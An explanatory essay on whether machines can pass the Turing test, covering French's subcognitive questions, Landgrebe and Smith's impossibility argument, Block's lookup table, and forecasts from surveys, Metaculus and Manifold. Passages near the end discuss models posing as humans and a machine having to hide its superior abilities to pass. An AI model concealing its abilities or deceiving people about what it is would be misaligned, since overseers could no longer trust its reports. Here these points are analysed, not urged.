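French's interrogator prepares by polling people from her own culture. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, for a computer company and for air-filled bags worn on the feet for walking on water. They rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, as the surname of an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and as the surname of a glamorous film star. She asks fifty to a hundred such questions and averages the ratings for each. She then puts the same questions to both witnesses and identifies the one whose ratings are closer to the averages as the human.

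No dictionary lists "Flugly", but French thought it would make a rather cute name for a teddy bear and a hopeless one for a film star. It brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly", and even its "ugly" suggests the Ugly Duckling. Other questions use ordinary words, such as "Rate purses as weapons" or "Rate banana splits as medicine". He rated dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places because children hide in piles of them, a use that no definition of dry leaves would mention. The interrogator could also time the witnesses' responses, since people recognise "butter" as a word sooner after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog".

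Kapor later made a similar argument about bodily experience, but he named no question that would expose a machine, while French gave more than a dozen. French also required the machine to pose as a member of the interrogator's own culture, so Goostman's excuse that English was its second language would have given it away at once.

French considered all this a defect of the test. He imagined islanders who have seen no flying animal except seagulls, and who agree that a machine flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would both fail. He thought the Turing test was just as narrow, because it detected only human intelligence.

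### Learning the associations from text

The step most open to attack is the claim that only a human life can supply human associations. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to get them from the web. His program used a search engine that indexed about 350 million pages, and counted how often words appeared close together. For Flugly it looked for words beginning with "Flu":

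| Flugly as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Pages on the subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

Turney got the ratings by rescaling the three proportions to a range of 1 to 10. The ratings are in the order French expected. But the only page about an actress described a campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, so that count had nothing to do with how the name sounds.

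French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested Turney's program on new questions and found that it did badly. When they asked 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things, the students put slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks at the top. The program put slimeballs at the bottom and rated lawyers most like computers, cats and telephones. It also chose John as the best of twenty names for a mother, because "mother" usually appears near "father" and the program only counted neighbouring words.

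French and Labiouse added that a better program would still fail, because an interrogator could try it out beforehand and keep only the questions it answered badly. To pass, the machine would have to match people on every possible question. This tactic is fair in an adversarial test, but it makes French's argument much narrower. The interrogator now has to know which program she will face and practise on it, as well as poll the public.

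By 2012 French was less sure that a machine had to live a human life to pass the test. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (French, 2012), he imagined a computer with recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard, said and read. Researchers had already recorded 85 per cent of one child's waking life up to age three. He asked whether it was "so far-fetched" that a machine might use such data to build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass.

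Later that year, French (2012) was more pessimistic, writing in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that the goal of passing would "probably never be achieved", because there would always be odd facts about human bodies and minds to ask about. For example, if you put your palms together and fold down the two middle fingers until their knuckles touch, you can separate every other pair of fingertips except the ring fingers. A computer without hands can't try this, but any language model trained on French's article could have learned the answer from it. In his earlier article, he had foreseen that somebody would post the answer online. An interrogator therefore needs bodily facts that nobody has written about, or a machine that can't work them out from what people have written.

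Robert French expected that a machine would need recordings of people's whole lives to pass the Turing test. Language models trained mostly on text have passed fifteen-minute tests, although nobody questioned them in the way he proposed.

An Italian experiment from October 2026 comes closest to his Flugly questions. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with native speakers. In one half of the study, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other half, people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Sixty people took part in each half and answered fifty questions.

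When both options were invented, the language models' choices matched those of individual participants between 48.5 and 58.8 per cent of the time. Only one result, from Minerva, a small model trained largely on Italian, was significantly better than chance. fastText, a much simpler program that learns from text what short sequences of letters tend to mean, matched participants' choices 66 per cent of the time. When the options were real words, the best language model reached 60 per cent and fastText 58 per cent.

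These figures look low, but the participants also disagreed with one another. The average disagreement that Chen and colleagues report corresponds to about 71 per cent of people choosing one option and 29 per cent the other. Two people answering independently would then agree in about 59 per cent of cases:

0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59

On the questions with two invented options, fastText agreed with the participants more often than they agreed with each other. French's interrogator picks the witness whose answers are closer to the human average, so she would usually have taken fastText for the human. The researchers had used fastText's measurements to choose the items, which gave it an advantage, but the participants answered independently of it. FastText has no body or physical experience, so text evidently contains many of the associations that French thought people could acquire only by living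 in the world.

His questions might still have worked against the language models. GPT-4o's answers matched participants' only 50 to 54 per cent of the time when both options were invented words, so fifty questions would probably have been enough to expose it. The best models did about as well as a person when the options were real words, so those questions would not have exposed them.

Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble is how language models divide up words. GPT-4o splits the invented word *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, a real Italian ending meaning "little", but it splits *silargloipe* into four meaningless pieces. The models were also mostly trained on English, and all of them were well behind the best models of late 2026. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that people could partly guess the meanings of words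 that a language model had invented, even when they spoke different languages.

French's argument is about a test in which an expert interrogator prepares the questions in advance, although he believed that any sufficiently broad set of questions would end up testing the same associations. Evidence that programs without human lives can learn at least some of these associations has weakened his argument. But the passes in San Diego don't refute it, because no interrogator there brought a list of polled questions. A judge in the 2029 bet would have two hours with each candidate, which is enough time to use such a list.

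### Conversation as a system nobody can model

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe, then at the German company Cognotekt, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that a computer can only run mathematical models and that no such model can capture human dialogue, so no program can reproduce it. Since they also held that a generally intelligent machine must be able to converse, they concluded that such a machine is impossible.

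They did not consider the Turing test a useful criterion for general intelligence. But if no machine can converse convincingly, none can pass a thorough Turing test.

Landgrebe and Smith gave three reasons why nobody could train a machine "to engage convincingly in human conversation". They argued first that the mathematics does not fit conversation, because what people say next depends on much more than the last remark. Their second reason was that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough of them for a machine to learn from. Their third was that speakers leave a lot unsaid, which a machine can't recover from the words alone. At the time, they could fairly say that nothing from ELIZA to Siri had come close.

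The claim that nobody could ever have enough data now faces the strongest counterevidence. GPT-4.5 learned from text, and interrogators picked it over a real person in 73 per cent of five-minute games. The mathematical obstacle also looks smaller than it did, because a language model can predict from the whole conversation so far, up to a limit, rather than from the last remark alone. As for what people leave unsaid, a model can learn how others usually respond to a hint.

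Landgrebe and Smith developed the argument in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) summarises part of it by arguing that a machine can only partly imitate a human mind, just as a forecast only partly imitates the weather. The comparison suggests that a machine might do well for a while and then fail, as forecasts do, but not after how many minutes.

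Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated their case in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They accept that language models are partial models of a complex system, and give "mostly correct syntax" as an example of what a partial model can capture. They still deny that anyone can model the whole system, mainly because human behaviour is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases don't tell you what will happen to one case over time.

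They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Someone who starts with 100 euros has 105 on average after one round. But after one win and one loss, in either order, the same person has:

100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 90 euros

Over many rounds nearly every player loses, although the average across all players keeps growing. Landgrebe and Smith argue that training a model has a related weakness. Training reduces the model's average error on past examples, which guarantees good results only if future examples come from the same distribution. They argue that this is never quite the case, because people and their surroundings keep changing.

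The argument is weak where it infers that a machine is certain to fail because nothing guarantees that it will succeed. A method can work without proof that it will, and people also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. Testing a machine would then show whether it can do the same in conversation.

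The imitation game also requires less than their argument assumes. They write that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path among many, but a witness needs only one path. Turing had made a similar point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answers, but if asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among figures from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

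Landgrebe and Smith respond to the experimental evidence mainly by criticising benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which companies compare their models. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious faults in 59 per cent of them. Models could also reproduce some of the benchmark's published solutions from memory. These are good reasons to distrust benchmark scores, but they carry much less weight against the Turing test experiments, which Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss. Interrogators make up their questions as they go, so there are no published answers for a model to memorise.

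They have a better criticism of rankings in which members of the public vote for the chatbot reply they prefer. They argue that these rankings reward answers that persuade typical users and reveal little about long, demanding conversations. The same is true of a five-minute Turing test, especially when researchers have used thousands of earlier games to improve the prompt.

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 argument applied to any open conversation, and experiments have refuted it for short ones. The remaining claim, about conversation "in its full generality", matters only for a long and searching test, and the results so far do not affect it. The claim would be easier to test if Landgrebe and Smith said how long a partial model can sustain a conversation.

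Even if they are right, the answer to Turing's question of whether an imaginable computer could pass could still be yes. They say they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its workings are known, but they argue that nobody can discover the workings of a brain, which they estimate has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

### A machine that stores every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test by looking up its replies. Its builders list every conversation that could take place within the time allowed and write a sensible reply for the machine at each point. The machine then finds the conversation so far in the list and types the reply. Block wanted to show that a machine could pass without intelligence, but his example also shows that passing is possible in principle, because a typed conversation of limited length can go only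 a finite number of ways and a large enough list would cover them all.

The table would have to be very large. Suppose the interrogator types 100 words in all, from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible inputs is:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry on every atom, the builders would need 10³²⁰ such universes. If they left out nonsense, and only ten of the 10,000 words made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ inputs would remain, which is still far too many. A judge who typed 20 words a minute for two hours would produce 2,400 words, which would raise the number of possible inputs to 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ if all 10,000 words were allowed at each point.

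No language model can work as a lookup table. The weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, which would allow about six bits for every three-word input and none for longer ones. The number of possible word sequences also undermines the argument of Landgrebe and Smith, who expect machines to fail on sequences that are absent from their training material. Almost every conversation more than a few words long is such a sequence, including those in which language models have passed the Turing test.

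Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that no possible computer could pass a typed test of fixed length, even a long one with expert judges. It could also answer French's questions, since its builders could poll people about Flugly and store suitable ratings. But French was writing about machines that people might build in the foreseeable future. Landgrebe and Smith could accept the example too, because nobody could ever compile the table. The experiments with language models don't affect Block's argument, which doesn't depend on what existing programs can do.

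Shieber mentions a proposal to add a rule that the machine's program and data must be small relative to what it can do. This would disqualify Block's machine, which could not be built anyway because its table would not fit in the universe. Any machine that actually takes the test therefore has to produce suitable replies from far less storage than the table would need.

Block's example therefore doesn't help predict when a machine will pass the test. That date depends on when somebody finds a program that is small enough to build and good enough at conversation. Block's table is impossibly large, and it was as possible in principle in 1950 as it is now, so it doesn't show how hard such a program will be to find.

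## Surveys and prediction markets on a harder test

In March 2009 three researchers asked 21 people who were trying to build programs that could pass the Turing test when one would succeed. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers, which came from participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Since then forecasting websites have collected hundreds more predictions, many of them about a much harder test than any a machine has passed.

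### The survey of 2009

Eleven of the 21 were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The survey described the Turing test only as carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human. When some participants asked what this meant, the researchers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might get through a five-minute one with tricks, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Those who didn't ask may have had the shorter test in mind.

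Each participant gave a best guess and several dates with different degrees of confidence. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance of a pass by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. According to a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), 15 of the 21 participants expected a pass by the 2040s. When participants were asked to assume an extra 100 billion dollars a year of funding, their predictions moved by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow the work down.

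AI Impacts suspects that these people were unusually optimistic because they had chosen to attend a conference on general intelligence. They also answered on paper and not anonymously, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Attendees at a 2006 conference of AI researchers, most of whom did not work on general intelligence, were clearly less optimistic. Forty-one per cent of them said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, although that is harder than passing the Turing test.

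Even the supposed optimists were too cautious about short tests. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute, three-party test in 2025, fifteen years before their median date. Whether a machine can pass the one-hour version is still unknown, because nobody seems to have published such a test with a current model.

### How many forecasts become one number

The survey reported medians, so an answer of 2500 affects the result no more than an answer of 2080. The later date would raise a mean more, which matters for one of the markets below.

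*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) reports forecasts from eight members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. Each named the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of a machine able to pass a hard Turing test. Their answers were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. The group published the mean, about 2041, which is later than the median of 2038 because of the last two answers.

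Participants on Metaculus, a forecasting website, submit forecasts instead of betting. For a question about a date, each participant enters a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. The site combines the curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median of the combined curve.

A prediction market uses bets instead. Traders buy shares that pay a fixed amount if something happens, and the price serves as the probability. Fortune describes a case on the betting site Kalshi in which the odds were 15 per cent, so a 15-dollar bet would have paid 100 dollars. A trader who thinks the true chance is 30 per cent expects to profit at that price, and buying shares pushes the price up. Manifold, the most useful market for forecasts about the Turing test, runs mainly on play money.

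### Two hours with experts

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, later wrote one with a more precise test, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Its three adjectives have definitions:

- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for "at least two consecutive hours".
- "Informed" means that every judge and every human witness has "an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI" and of the ways it fails.
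- "Adversarial" means that the judges "make a good-faith attempt" to unmask the AI, while the human witnesses try just as sincerely to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human witnesses. Barnett's example has five human witnesses, so the AI passes if at least half the judges pick one of the humans as most likely to be the machine.

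Barnett's test is hard because of the two hours with experts, but its passing criterion is lenient. A judge guessing among the six candidates would pick the machine one time in six, yet the machine would still pass if the judges picked it half the time. If ten judges couldn't tell it from the humans, it would fail only about once in 400 tests, whereas the same machine would fail the ranking rule of the 2029 bet in 44 per cent of trials.

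| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 171 | 7 February 2029 | July 2026 to November 2033 |
| September 2025 | 174 | 11 April 2029 | September 2026 to December 2033 |
| October 2025 | 175 | 10 May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 |

Each month without a pass rules out some early dates, so the median drifts later even if nobody learns anything new. Its move of three months over an eight-month period is therefore no sign of growing doubt. The October forecast on Metaculus implied a one-in-four chance of a pass by early November 2026. Nobody appears to have reported one by then, which is consistent with that forecast. But the forecast is more than a year old, and models have improved a good deal since.

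Barnett's question depends on someone holding a suitable test. Tying a forecast to an existing contest is even riskier. In September 2021, for example, five people answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), with a median forecast of July 2031. The contest had already stopped using hidden humans, and Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" after about a month.

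In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60 per cent. The question was closed and awaiting a verdict in December 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, discusses the silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges. Its author doubted that any system would manage this by July 2024, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave a 25 per cent chance that a system would do so by that date and also meet some other criteria.

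### Odds on the 2029 bet

In September and October 2025, about 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance on the page of Barnett's question about the bet. Traders on Manifold were much less confident:

- 58 per cent in April 2025
- 60 per cent in July 2025, in a smaller duplicate market
- 52 per cent in November 2025

The July figure comes from Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. The November figure is listed under related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

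Both groups had seen the same models, so something else must explain the gap. Manifold's traders may have had little reason to correct a wrong price. A trader who thought the probability was 85 per cent could have bought at 60 and expected a gain of about 42 per cent, but in play money and after a wait of more than four years.

The Metaculus forecasts also look odd together. A median of May 2029 for the test with expert judges implies perhaps a 55 per cent chance by the end of that year, 30 percentage points below the site's odds on the bet. Forecasters may have assumed that the bet's committee would choose ordinary judges, since the bet's rules don't require experts. They may also have counted on the session the foundation is due to hold in 2029, while nobody has promised to hold Barnett's test.

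### Manifold's expected year

The largest Manifold market on the subject had about 1,100 traders by 2025. Manifold's *AGI When?* (the letters stand for artificial general intelligence) pays out on the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". For the details it refers traders to the 2029 bet and to a question of Barnett's. The page shows a single expected year, which has moved a lot:

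| When the page showed it | Expected year |
|---|---|
| Between September 2024 and April 2025 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2031 |
| May 2025 | 2034 |
| Probably between May 2025 and February 2026 | 2046 |
| March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 |

The first and fourth dates are inferences. A copy of the page stored in December 2025 shows 2032, but its comments and low trading volume belong to an earlier period. A copy stored in May 2026 shows 2046, but it lacks comments that traders had posted by March. The forecast year probably rose to 2046 and then fell by eight to ten years. The storage dates alone would suggest that traders moved it fourteen years later in about five months, while models were improving.

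Still, the forecast date was later in March 2026 than in April 2025. Between those months, traders discussed *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the first version of Jones and Bergen's three-party study. One trader bought shares in an early date because of the paper. Another replied that a five-minute test with ordinary participants was far from a high-quality test.

The way Manifold calculates the year explains part of the rise. In spring 2025 a trader noticed that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62 per cent, although the page showed 2031. Another trader replied on Manifold that the page gives a weighted sum and not a median. If the early 62 per cent averaged 2027, the other 38 per cent must have averaged about 2037 or 2038:

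0.62 × 2027 + 0.38 × 2037.5 ≈ 2031

The last available answer is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". Traders who think no machine will ever pass have to buy it. Each percentage point that moves from 2028 to 2049 adds about a fifth of a year to the average, so a growing minority of these traders can make the headline year much later without changing the median.

To test this explanation, suppose a share *p* of the probability is on the years before 2030, averaging 2028, and the rest is on 2049. The expected year is then 2049 − 21*p*. If the expected year is 2036, *p* can be as high as 62 per cent, and if it is 2038, 52 per cent. The March 2026 figures could therefore be consistent with a median before 2030, but only if almost all the remaining probability is on the late 2040s. For an expected year of 2046, *p* can't exceed 14 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 52 per cent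 that Manifold's own traders gave Kurzweil in November 2025.

Thin trading probably explains more of the 2046 estimate. One trader complained on Manifold that a single player could shift the expected year significantly, and that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. While the trader was writing the comment, 2043 jumped to 13 per cent.

Other traders doubted that anyone would hold the test. One asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that there were probably no plans for any. A third sold some shares because earlier comments suggested that the market needed someone "bothering to make the test". The market's terms require only that a capable system exist, not a formal result, so this doubt is a weaker reason to choose a late year and is really about how Manifold would recognise such a system. The same doubt should have pushed forecasts on Barnett's question later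 by more, because Metaculus settles that question only when somebody publishes a credible report of a pass, but its median stayed in 2029 throughout 2025.

The trader who sold also reasoned that companies would keep their best models "heavily constrained to not appear human". If so, a pass would have to wait for a less scrupulous developer, perhaps for years. In another discussion, on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a trader guessed the delay would be a year or two. The experiments offer little support for this view, since GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 all posed as people when told to. A model might refuse to keep lying to an expert for two hours, but nobody has shown that one would.

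A machine might also fail because it knows too much. Participants in the 2009 survey anticipated this, and one thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend money on teaching a computer to do that.

In short tests, a persona prompt has solved most of this problem with little effort. Two hours with experts would be a harder test, and a stronger model would have to conceal more of its ability. This difficulty is a better reason to forecast a late date than models' refusal to pose as human, but better prompts and further training will probably reduce it.

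### A capable machine and a recorded pass

These forecasts differ in whether they predict a machine's ability to pass or a recorded pass. Samotsvety's forecasters estimated when developers would build a system "capable of passing", and *AGI When?* has similar wording. Barnett's question requires a published report, and the 2029 bet requires an official session or a concession. A capable machine could exist for years before anyone recorded a pass. One trader on Manifold asked how anybody could know that existing AI wouldn't pass already.

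For the bet, the chance of a recorded pass is roughly a product of three probabilities: that a capable machine exists by 2029, that the foundation holds a session with a suitably prepared machine, and that the machine then gets past a small panel of judges. Take 96 per cent for each of the first two. A machine that judges can't distinguish from the humans has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one of three trials, and a 59 per cent chance of passing at least two. The results are:

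0.96 × 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85

0.96 × 0.96 × 0.59 ≈ 0.54

The first matches the odds on Metaculus, and the second falls within Manifold's range. Two people could therefore agree completely about the machines and still differ by 30 points because they read an unclear rule differently. There is no evidence that forecasters did this calculation, and a machine that seems more human than real people would do better than these figures. But odds of 85 per cent leave very little room for a missed session, a strict committee or bad luck.

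The Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that an AI system would pass a Turing test for speech in 2025. His prediction was the subject of a small Manifold market, *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's own verdict, even if others disagreed with it, so traders were forecasting his judgement as much as the quality of synthetic speech. The market closed with a "no" in December 2025.

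### Whether the test is worth forecasting

The eight Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of a capable system by 2030 at 31 per cent on average. In a reply to their post, a reader named aogara called the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast, because judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A machine could also pass the test but be kept from replacing many workers by regulation or high costs. Aogara proposed forecasting AI's effects instead, such as economic growth, or the first year in which the world uses at least 30 per cent more energy than in any earlier year.

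Yagudin answered that the group had told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore awkward edge cases. This protects the forecast from technicalities but gives up the main advantage of a test, that people can agree on whether a machine has passed it. Aogara replied that the vague concept behind the definition fails in important ways. Sempere pointed out that economic growth is also a poor measure, since Wikipedia is worth far more than it adds to growth.

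Manifold's traders had a similar argument after the creator of a group of markets on general intelligence deleted their account, leaving the term vaguely defined. One trader, dreev, suggested using the long, informed, adversarial test. Dreev thought it unlikely that anything less than general intelligence could pass hours of questioning by an expert, and noted that many traders already knew the test. Another trader expected the test to produce many false positives and false negatives. This trader argued that judges who had studied the weaknesses of current models would ask trick questions, which would be useless two years later and which many humans would also fail.

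The last part of that objection is weaker than it looks, because Barnett's criterion compares the machine with human witnesses, and a trick question that fools both equally often doesn't help a judge tell them apart. The objection about effects is much harder to answer. To pass, a machine must reason well, but it must also invent a life and conceal what it knows, skills that are of little use in a laboratory or an office. Machines could therefore have very large effects before one passes, so a forecast of the pass date is a poor guide to when those effects will arrive.

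An early pass would be more informative, because a machine that got through two hours of expert questioning would have few gaps that show up in text. Longterm Wiki quotes a Metaculus question that makes a two-hour adversarial test one requirement for general AI, alongside others such as robotic skills. Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August 2026 article in *Science* whose authors object that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about general intelligence, long after researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark.
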